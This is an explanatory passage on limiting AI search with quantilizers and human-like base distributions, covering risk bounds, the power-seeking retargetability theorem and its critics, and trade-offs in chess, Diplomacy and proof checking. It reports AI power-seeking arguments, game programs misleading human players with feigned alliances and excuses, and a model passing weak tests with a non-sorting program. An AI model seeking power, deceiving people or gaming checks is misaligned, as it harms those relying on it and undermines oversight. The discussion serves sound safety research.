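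MIRI acknowledges in its announcement that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. But the multiplier grows with the number of steps only for harms that come from a combination of steps. If each step does its own separate harm, the total expected harm is at most 1/q times the base distribution's total, no matter how many steps there are.

Assuming that harms are separate can be dangerous. In one contrived example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute, and both choices are equally ordinary. Another computer records each purchase as 0 and each sale as 1, and after a million minutes it runs the record as a program. One possible record is the code for a hostile AI. Quantilizing each trade would produce that record only by an extraordinary coincidence. But an AI that produced it deliberately would pass a safety check that added up the harm from each trade, because no single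 trade is more than twice as likely as usual.

Quantilizing whole policies avoids this problem. A policy is a complete rule for what to do in each situation. The algorithm in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* chooses among policies instead of single actions, so the cap applies to the entire course of action. At q = 0.01, the 36 consecutive pressure cuts could happen at most once in about 690 million periods. However, all 36 decisions share the same cap. If the generator spreads it evenly, each monthly choice can become only about 14 percent more likely than it was among the engineers' decisions.

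### Choosing from a list

Giving a manager several proposals adds another round of selection. If a 0.01-quantilizer supplies ten plans for the water company, the chance that at least one is disastrous is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. A manager who picks from the list at random still has a 1 percent chance of choosing a disaster, but if the pressure cut has the largest forecast saving, a manager who always picks the largest will choose it whenever it is on the list. The quantilizer makes the pressure cut 100 times as likely as it was among the engineers' plans, and this manager makes it nearly ten times as likely again.

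The manager may also recognize a bad plan and reject it. The table shows the chance of disaster for different detection rates, assuming the manager judges each plan independently and never rejects a good one.

| Share of disastrous plans the manager catches | One plan offered | Ten offered, manager drawn to the disastrous one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 9.6% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
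| 99.9% | 0.001% | 0.01% |

The engineers' unreviewed plans are disastrous 0.01 percent of the time. To match that rate, the manager must catch 99 percent of disastrous plans when the generator offers one plan, and 99.9 percent when it offers ten.

A fairer comparison would include the review that engineers' plans already get. If the manager catches 90 percent of the engineers' disastrous plans, the company's existing risk is 1 in 100,000. To match that, the manager would have to catch 99.9 percent of disastrous plans if the quantilizer proposes a single plan and 99.99 percent if it proposes a list of ten. In general, the share of disastrous plans that the manager misses has to fall by the same factor as their number rises.

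More reviewers could achieve this if their mistakes are independent. Two reviewers who each catch 90 percent of bad plans would together catch 99 percent, and three would catch 99.9 percent. But if all three read the same forecast and none knows about the groundwater, the second and third add almost nothing. Bad plans near the top of a ranking may also be unusually hard to catch if, like Armstrong's marketing worlds, they ranked highly because they look good.

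False alarms matter too if the manager keeps asking for new plans until one seems acceptable. A manager who catches 99 percent of disastrous plans but rejects half of the good ones will end up with a disastrous plan about 2 times in 10,000, twice the rate in the table. To show with 95 percent confidence that a manager misses no more than 1 disastrous plan in 1,000, the company would have to plant about 3,000 disastrous plans among the proposals and see the manager catch them all.

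### The retargetability theorem

The arguments for limiting search mostly concern plans at the very top of a ranking. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) identifies a danger that doesn't depend on how hard an AI searches. If most of the outcomes an AI could aim for require it to gain power first, even a choice made with fairly little search will usually favor gaining power.

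Their simplest example uses the video game Pac-Man. A ghost is about to catch the player's character, who can die now, or escape and then eat either a cherry or an apple. Suppose an AI assigns utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these three outcomes in some order. A maximizer chooses the outcome worth 10. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5.

| Utility of death, cherry, apple | Maximizer's chance of surviving | Satisficer's chance of surviving |
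|---|---|---|
| 10, 5, 0 | 0 | ½ |
| 10, 0, 5 | 0 | ½ |
| 5, 10, 0 | 1 | ½ |
| 5, 0, 10 | 1 | ½ |
| 0, 10, 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 5, 10 | 1 | 1 |

The maximizer stays alive under four of the six orderings. The satisficer prefers survival under two, is indifferent under four and never prefers death. Averaged over all six orderings, each agent's chance of surviving is two-thirds. An agent that picked one of the three outcomes at random would have the same chance, because two of the three require survival.

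The theorem generalizes this count. It compares the outcomes available without power (group A) with those that require power (group B). A decision rule is retargetable from A to B if, whenever an arrangement of utilities makes it favor A, some rearrangement makes it favor B. In the game, swapping death's utility with either the cherry's or the apple's does this. If every arrangement that favors A has n such rearrangements, and no two share one, then at least n times as many arrangements favor B as favor A. For example, if gaining power opens up 500 times as many options, at least 500 times as many arrangements favor gaining it.

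This argument doesn't depend on how strongly the agent optimizes. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the result holds for any decision rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the available options. Such rules include satisficing, minimizing expected utility, and, when all the options start out equally likely, best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting. The two also prove the result for a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution.

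The options here are the outcomes an AI can choose between, rather than its individual movements. Turner and Tadepalli compare the distinction to driving to a randomly chosen destination versus turning the steering wheel at random. An AI that acts at random will rarely gain power, because gaining power usually takes a long series of well-chosen actions. Their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, another video game, gives an example. Most of the possible screens lie outside the first room, so most ways of rewarding the final screen favor leaving that room. But an early learning algorithm called DQN never found its way out, so no choice of rewards could make it leave. Better algorithms can reach more outcomes, which makes them more useful but also easier to retarget towards outcomes that require power.

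### Whether a human base distribution escapes the theorem

People don't propose all outcomes equally often, so a human base distribution breaks the symmetry that the theorem needs. Suppose the water company's plans have three possible results: the engineers keep control of the valves, an automatic system controls one district, or it controls the whole city. The engineers would propose plans with the first result 98 percent of the time and plans with each of the others 1 percent. A score can rank these results in six orders. The table counts the orders under which a quantilizer is more likely to choose automatic control, more likely to leave the engineers in control, or equally likely to do either.

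| q | Favor automatic control | Equal | Favor the engineers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 0.03 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At q = 0.5, no score can make the quantilizer favor automatic control. At q = 0.01, it behaves like a maximizer, and twice as many orders favor automatic control as favor the engineers. A lopsided base distribution therefore avoids the theorem's conclusion if q is well above the share of human plans that seek power. This protection comes from the 1/q bound, so it fails when q is close to or below that share.

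A satisficer that chooses evenly among acceptable outcomes has no such protection at any threshold. This supports an early objection to Armstrong's proposal, which was that lowering the threshold does little by itself. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't apply to an AI whose decisions can't be retargeted, and aren't a concern if the AI's goals match people's interests.

### How much the theorem predicts

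The theorem counts possible goals but does not establish which goals a real AI will have. Thorstad makes this objection to the earlier paper the theorem builds on, which proved a similar result for optimal agents. An agent that values being shut down more than anything else will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would make it resist, because it acts on the values it has. The count would matter if the agent could easily have ended up with one of those rearrangements, but that needs a separate argument.

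Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how someone divides up the world. In the earlier paper's example, shutdown is a single state and staying on leads to several, so most arrangements of rewards favor staying on. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave and where it can only count sheep. By the same theorem, most arrangements of rewards now favor entering Dreamland. If that prediction is right, designers have an easy way to make an agent harmless. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would regard all the sheep-counting states as much the same, then counting states is not a good guide to behavior.

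Even if power is useful for most goals, that doesn't show how much power an agent will seek or what the agent will sacrifice to get it. Money is useful for many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, because other things matter to Thorstad too. A score for a plan generator leaves out many of those things, so the argument is less reassuring about a generator than about a person.

In the 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner also turned against the theorems, describing both papers as "irrelevant counting arguments" and regretting thousands of hours of work on power-seeking theorems. Turner blames the mistaken idea that reinforcement learning produces agents that try to maximize reward. The essay quotes an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope to show how counting can mislead. A neural network that learns four-digit addition from examples could fit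 them perfectly and still get almost every other sum wrong. Vastly more functions do this than add correctly, yet trained networks do learn to add.

These objections are strongest when someone uses the theorem to predict what goals a trained network will pursue. A generator that ranks plans by an explicit score is closer to the theorem's assumptions, because its designers set the score and its search acts on it. Turner's essay still lists the worry that people will turn AIs into agents and instruct them to complete large projects. But "most scores favor power" doesn't mean that the water company's score, forecast savings, probably does, because the company didn't pick it by shuffling numbers among outcomes. The narrower result that remains is that searching less hard doesn't by itself steer a generator away from plans that gain power. Something else has to, such as the base distribution,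 a restriction on outcomes or a better score.

### A known multiplier or a delayed disaster

A cap on density ratios might, for example, let an AI be at most 100 times as likely as people to propose any given plan. Such a cap completely rules out only the plans that people would never propose, since 100 times zero is zero. People who agree on this can still disagree about whether the cap makes an AI safe.

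The case for relying on a cap is that it replaces an unknown risk with one that designers can calculate. Without a cap, a search can take a plan that people would propose once in a trillion times and return it every time, and nobody would know beforehand which plan. If no plan can become more than 100 times as likely as it was among human proposals, designers can work backwards from the risk they are willing to accept. If the water company screened its engineers' plans until only 1 in a million was disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer would return a disaster at most 1 time in 10,000, no more often than the engineers proposed one before the screening. A reviewer who caught 90 percent of the remaining disasters would reduce that to 1 in 100,000. The calculation also covers harms that nobody has thought of, provided the screening removes those too or they were rare to begin with. People accept some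 chance of failure in dams and medicines, and could reasonably hold a plan generator to the same standard.

The objection is that managing risk this way assumes people can survive a failure and learn from it. If low pressure lets in dirty groundwater that makes customers ill, the company can forbid low pressure, and that disaster shouldn't happen again. After an irreversible disaster, nobody can correct the system and try again. If each request carries a 1 in 100 chance of such a disaster, the chance of getting through 1,000 requests is about 1 in 23,000. Reducing the risk to 1 in 10,000 only postpones the problem, because a widely used AI might receive thousands of requests in a morning. Any fixed risk above zero makes disaster almost certain eventually. The base rate would also be a guess, because no record of past plans can include one that ended civilization.

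A larger possible loss also reduces how much selection is worthwhile, and if the loss is large enough, no selection is. When a disaster costs the water company $200 million, the best q is about 0.046, and at $2 billion it is about 0.46. Above about $4.3 billion, the company does best with q = 1, which means using its engineers' plans as they are. Carey's analysis reaches the same conclusion by a different argument, that copying people is the only strategy with a guarantee when unmeasured effects have no limit in either direction.

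Both arguments are correct, but for different tasks. The engineers' plans for reducing leakage have practically no chance of ending civilization, and multiplying that chance by 100 still leaves it negligible. The worst outcome is terrible but local, so a known multiplier is a real protection. People's plans for modifying viruses or building more powerful AI may already carry a small risk of irreversible harm, and multiplying that risk by 100 could be unacceptable even for one use.

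The total risk of irreversible harm can also stay limited over many uses if the risk falls quickly enough. If an AI carried a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in its first year and the risk halved every year after that, the total would never exceed 2 percent. Raising q can lower the risk only to that of people's own plans, so any further reduction would have to come from better reviewers, more complete lists of forbidden plans or a safer base distribution.

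## How much usefulness the limits cost

A limit doesn't reduce usefulness where a harder search would only find more flaws in the score. True value often peaks and then falls as selection gets stronger, and quantilizers beat the maximizers in all three of Carey's games. A limit greatly reduces usefulness when much better plans exist, the score correctly ranks them higher, and people would hardly ever propose them.

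### Plans that people almost never propose

Suppose that one in a billion of the plans the engineers might write would end the water company's leakage safely and cheaply, and that these plans rank at the top. A 0.01-quantilizer would return one of them once in 10 million requests. To return one of them half the time, it would need a q of 2 in a billion, which could make a plan up to 500 million times as likely as it was among the engineers' plans. Since one in 10,000 of the engineers' plans is disastrous, the bound on the chance of disaster would be far above 1, which guarantees nothing.

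More generally, let g be the share of human plans that would work, d the share that would be disastrous, and s the chance of success the designers want. The largest q that gives them this chance is g/s. The guaranteed limit on the chance of disaster is then

d/q = s × d/g.

The guarantee therefore depends on how much rarer disastrous plans are than working ones. For a 50% chance of success and at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster, disastrous plans must be at least 500 times rarer than working ones. If one plan in a billion works, at most two in a trillion may be disastrous, and confirming that by testing would require trying about 1.5 trillion plans without finding a disastrous one.

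The real risk may be much lower than the bound, because a disastrous plan passes such a strict selection only if it scores about as well as the plans that work. In that case, though, the protection comes from the score, and the limit adds almost nothing.

Some rare plans are combinations of less rare ideas. If a plan needs three ideas that an engineer would each have once in 1,000 tries, the combination would come up once in a billion tries. A generator that can tell whether each idea helps before looking for the next could find all three with about 3,000 samples. This takes far less computing but doesn't reduce the risk, because a harmful combination of three steps could also become a billion times as likely.

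The best-known example of a good choice that people rarely make is move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page puts the chance of a person playing it at 1 in 10,000. A 0.01-quantilizer over human moves would play it at most 1 time in 100. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand stories about surprising AI behavior, AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, recalls that some Go players thought the operator had made a mistake. He says people now consider such a move reasonable. An AI that stayed close to today's players could probably play it more often, but only because an earlier AI had searched further than people do.

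In the fourth game, Lee Sedol won with a move that DeepMind rates as equally unlikely. A person who thinks for a long time can find moves that hardly anyone would play at first sight. The base distribution should therefore describe what people propose after careful work. If it described their first ideas, the limit would reduce the AI's usefulness more than necessary.

### What the samples cost

To return one plan, a quantilizer that samples from a language model must write and score about 1/q plans. In exchange it gets log₂(1/q) bits of selection. If each plan costs one cent to write and score, the price rises as follows:

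| q | Bits of selection | Cost of one plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.6 | $1 |
| One in a million | 20 | $10,000 |
| One in a billion | 30 | $10 million |

Each extra bit doubles the cost, but whether that matters depends on the task. A water company that needs ten plans a year would hardly notice a cost of $1 per plan, and might pay $10,000 for a plan that saves millions. A system that talks to customers can do far less searching. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) rejects best-of-n sampling for live speech, because the system would have to finish and compare all its candidate replies before it could begin to speak.

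A generator can save computation by dropping weak candidates before finishing them, as in Speculative Rejection, which *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes. A commenter on *Quantilizers and Generative Models* described another option. If the training examples include their scores, a designer can ask the model directly for a plan of the kind that scored in the top 5 percent. This takes one sample instead of 20, but it relies on the model having learned what distinguishes such plans.

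The most thorough option is to train a model on the selected answers, so that a single sample is about as good as the best of n. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models. It shows that best-of-n sampling produces the same distribution as KL-penalized training in which the score is essentially the logarithm of an answer's percentile and the penalty strength is 1/(n − 1), which shrinks as n grows. A model can therefore be trained to match the best-of-n distribution directly.

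It can also repeat the process. Taking the best of two samples from a model that already imitates best-of-two is the same as taking the best of four from the original. After 30 perfect rounds, the model would match the best of about a billion original samples, even though no round would need more than a few samples per request.

Real training rounds are imperfect because each learns from a limited sample. If a plan has a one in a billion chance and the first round draws a million samples, the plan will almost certainly not be among them. The model can only learn what the better sampled plans have in common, which may or may not lead it towards the rare one. Each round also doubles how much more likely a harmful plan can become. The compute needed for sampling discourages designers from choosing a very small q, and this kind of training removes that obstacle without making a small q any safer.

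*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps best-of-n sampling but trains the model to supply better candidates. The model learns to mix its best answers with more varied ones, which gives the selection step a wider range to choose from. But capping n then keeps proposals close to what the trained model usually produces, which may no longer be close to what people would propose.

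### Chess programs that stay close to people

Chess is a good place to measure how much playing strength a program loses by staying close to human play, because researchers can record both how well it plays and how often its moves match a person's. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks that learned from human games and predict people's moves much better than ordinary chess engines do. Maia doesn't look ahead. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) report in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the version imitating players rated about 1900 is hundreds of rating points weaker than those players.

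Jacob and colleagues added a small search, which explored 50 possible lines of play before each move. At each position along a line, the search tries the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N/(n + 1).

Q is the average result the search has found for the move so far, and P is the probability that a person would play it. n is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total number of tries for all moves from this position. The larger c is, the more the search favors moves people would play over moves with the best estimated results. This works roughly like a penalty on KL divergence from human play.

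Without search, Maia correctly predicted 53.2 percent of moves by players rated about 1900. With search, it predicted 54.0 percent at c = 5, 54.3 percent at c = 2 and 52.4 percent at c = 0.5. Search also raised the accuracy of a Go network trained on professional games from 57.8 to 58.5 percent. At some settings, the program with search won over 90 percent of its games against the same network without search and also predicted human moves more accurately.

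A little search thus made these programs stronger and more human-like, probably because good players look ahead, and a program that doesn't will miss some of their moves. With too much search, the programs began to find moves that people don't.

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, tested a chess program called Allie against people, which Jacob and colleagues hadn't done with their chess and Go programs. Allie played 7,483 games against 2,412 people on the website Lichess. It learned to choose moves and judge positions entirely from human games. It also learned to predict how long a person would think, and one version searched more in positions where it predicted a person would take longer. The table compares three versions by how well they performed against players rated about 2500 (the top 0.5% on Lichess) and how often their preferred move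 matched a person's across all skill levels.

| Version of Allie | Performance rating | Moves that matched |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2136 | 55.7% |
| Equal search on every move | 2318 | 55.9% |
| More search where people think longer | 2528 | 55.9% |

The best version performed 392 rating points better than the one without search, a gap at which the stronger of two players should score about 90 percent. It was no less human-like by this measure, although the measure is an average and could hide a rare move that no person would play.

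Later programs predict human moves even more accurately. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) presents Maia-3, which matches 57.1 percent of moves on the same test without any search. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) combines a smaller version of Maia-3 with Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines. The human-trained network proposes 16 moves, Stockfish evaluates only those, and a separate small network adjusts their probabilities. In fast games by players rated above 3000, this raised the share of correct predictions from 60.1 to 66.1 percent.

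Matilda works much like a plan generator that scores only human proposals, and the list of 16 moves included the one the person played at least 99.7 percent of the time. Carlson measured prediction instead of playing strength, so we don't know how often the list included the best move. Human data at the highest level was also hard to collect. Before Carlson filtered the records, 76 to 98 percent of the moves in the sets of games rated 3000 and above came from engine accounts or accounts flagged for breaking the site's rules. A company that collects expert plans in a field where experts already use AI could have the same problem.

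These experiments show that search can raise a weak imitation to the level of good human players with little or no loss of human-likeness. They don't show that a program can play far better than people and still play like them. Monroe and colleagues used the same network design for Maia-3, which imitates people, and for the engine Leela Chess Zero, which gained over 100 rating points from it. But Maia-3 was trained on human games and Leela on games it played against itself, and Leela is the stronger player.

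### Games that need cooperation

In the board game Diplomacy, playing more like a human can make a program win more often. Seven players each control a European power and reveal their moves simultaneously. Only one can win outright, but players need each other's help to make progress. In the version most researchers use, players can't talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves.

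In chess, a program that trains only against itself can learn a strategy that works against anyone, because whatever one side gains the other loses. But cooperation allows many ways to signal and respond, and people use only a few. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares this to language, noting that programs that learned to communicate only with one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

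Jacob and colleagues had already applied a KL penalty to Diplomacy. With a fairly strong penalty, their program predicted people's moves as well as a pure imitator did and scored 1.4 times as much. With a much weaker penalty, it scored slightly higher than search with no penalty and also predicted people's moves better.

Bakhtin and colleagues then used a similar penalty throughout training to create Diplodocus. They entered two versions of it in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, along with two other programs. BRBot had learned the best responses to an imitation of human players, and DORA had learned by playing itself without human data. Each game had one program and six people, and each program played 50 games. An average player would score about 14 percent.

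| Program | Average score | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus, stronger penalty | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus, weaker penalty | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | 13% | 32 |

The margins of error are large, and Bakhtin and colleagues don't claim that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clearer. DORA plays a two-player version of Diplomacy at a superhuman level, but it did slightly worse than average when it had to work with people.

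Diplodocus's advantage came partly from how it modeled the other players. Its model kept them fairly close to human habits, but from the second turn on, Diplodocus chose its own moves with only a very small penalty for departing from those habits. A planner could likewise use human data to predict how people will react without limiting its own plans very much. That would bring most of the benefits of cooperation but little protection against dangerous plans.

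That approach did not always produce cautious or honest play. Dharna and colleagues quote Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop Cicero, the same company's program for negotiating in ordinary language. In one game, Diplodocus made a series of tactically useless moves that seemed to offer Zijlstra an alliance, then attacked as soon as he trusted it. Cicero's messages had to match its plans, so it generally didn't lie about them. When an honest message would have hurt its position, a filter blocked the message and Cicero sent nothing. It often apologized later for not seeing the other player's message in time, probably because people write this after a silence, and other players often accepted the excuse.

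That apology is ordinary human writing, so a limit on distance from human language would have allowed it. Zijlstra's examples are one player's memories, but they show how a program can use human-like moves to mislead people. Dharna and colleagues add that both programs took risks that experts would avoid, because the programs pursued the best average result, while people often give more weight to the worst case.

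A water company's plans depend on contractors understanding them, regulators approving them and customers putting up with the roadworks. A plan that resembles ordinary engineering is easier for all of them to work with, which offsets some of the usefulness lost by limiting the search. Resembling human proposals has no such advantage when success depends only on physics, as in choosing the best alloy for a valve.

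### Answers a computer can check exactly

A mathematical proof doesn't need to resemble human work if it is written for a proof checker, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules. AI systems wrote such proofs for major open problems in 2026. If each attempt has a one in a billion chance of being correct, a billion attempts have about a 63 percent chance of including a correct proof. The checker will reject all the wrong ones, so limiting the search would lose the proof without preventing any errors.

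However, the check has to be almost perfect. Suppose that one attempt in a billion is correct and the checker accepts one incorrect attempt in a million. It will then accept about 1,000 incorrect attempts for every correct one. For half of the accepted attempts to be correct, the checker could accept only about one incorrect attempt in a billion. Few methods of judging plans are nearly that accurate, which is why strong search works so much better for proofs than for advice.

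*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes experiments with language models in several fields with checkable answers. Each doubling of the number of samples raised the share of problems with at least one correct sample by a roughly constant amount. But here too, a correct sample becomes a correct answer only if something can reliably pick it out.

Dharna and colleagues also argue that well-defined goals, rigorous checks and scientists' judgment can turn an AI's unexpected ideas into discoveries. Their examples include designs for physics experiments that scientists first dismissed as impossible and later confirmed. Experiments are slower than proof checkers and can be dangerous, so this method is better suited to ideas that can be tested harmlessly than to untried changes to a city's water supply.

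Even an exact check establishes only the property it tests for. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to make sure the statement means what they intended. A correct answer, such as a working method for breaking a widely used cipher, can also be harmful. The tests in the MONA experiment were much weaker than a proof checker, and a model passed them with a sorting program that didn't sort.

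Many advisory tasks contain parts that a computer can check exactly. Once the water company has decided which mains to replace, a program can search without limit for a schedule that keeps every crew within its legal hours and uses the fewest days. The limit can then apply only to the choice of what to replace and how to operate the valves, where a plan may score well and still be disastrous. This recovers some of the lost usefulness, as long as the schedule can't cause harm through something the engineers forgot to include, such as closing every street around a hospital in the same week.

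### Competing with an unrestricted planner

If a limit makes a planner weaker, whoever adopts the limit may lose to someone who doesn't. This is most serious where two planners work directly against each other, as in war or trading. A small difference in strength can decide the outcome, and unusual plans have an extra advantage because the other side hasn't prepared for them. Dharna and colleagues give the example of Libratus, a poker program that beat top professionals in 2017 and sometimes bet around $10,000 on a pot of $100 or $200. Strong players had avoided such bets because they associated them with bad play, so they had little practice responding to them.

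Competition can also favor a less restricted planner even when it does worse on average. Suppose the water company uses a 0.1-quantilizer and a rival uses a 0.001-quantilizer. Under the earlier assumptions, the company's plan has an average forecast saving of $1.5 million and a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $200 million disaster. The rival's has an average forecast saving of $3.5 million and a 1 in 10 chance of the same disaster. After subtracting the expected cost of disaster, the company gains $1.3 million on average and the rival loses $16.5 million. But nine times out of ten, the rival avoids disaster and comes out about $2 million ahead of the company.

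If each company adopts one plan a year, the rival has a 59 percent chance of going five years without a disaster. By then it may have won the careful company's contracts. The rival's owners may not pay the full cost of a disaster, since customers bear much of the harm. Requiring companies to insure against such harm would reduce the rival's advantage, but only if the insurer could estimate the risk.

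The main reply to the competitive argument is that many tasks need only a modest improvement on ordinary human plans. The first steps of selection often bring the most benefit for the risk they add. If the values of human plans follow a bell curve and the score is accurate, a quantilizer's average plan exceeds the human average by the following amounts:

| q | Average improvement, in standard deviations | Largest possible increase in hidden costs |
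|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.75 | 10 times |
| 0.01 | 2.67 | 100 times |
| 0.001 | 3.37 | 1,000 times |
| One in a million | 4.95 | 1 million times |
| One in a billion | 6.16 | 1 billion times |

A 0.1-quantilizer gets more than a quarter of the improvement that a one-in-a-billion search would, and its limit on hidden harm is 100 million times tighter. For a company choosing which mains to replace, a plan consistently better than nine out of ten of its engineers' ideas is valuable. The company also saves the engineers' time, whatever the value of q. Even a planner that only imitates people could be worth using if it produces in minutes what takes a person a week.

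The reply is weaker where a few plans are worth far more than the rest. Suppose the share of plans worth more than t falls as 1/t². Each hundredfold cut in q then multiplies the average value by ten, so the gains keep growing instead of leveling off. Scientific research may be more like this, since one idea can be worth more than thousands of competent ones. A limit would reduce usefulness most in such fields, and people would be most tempted to remove it there, unless researchers can check the results before anyone acts on them.
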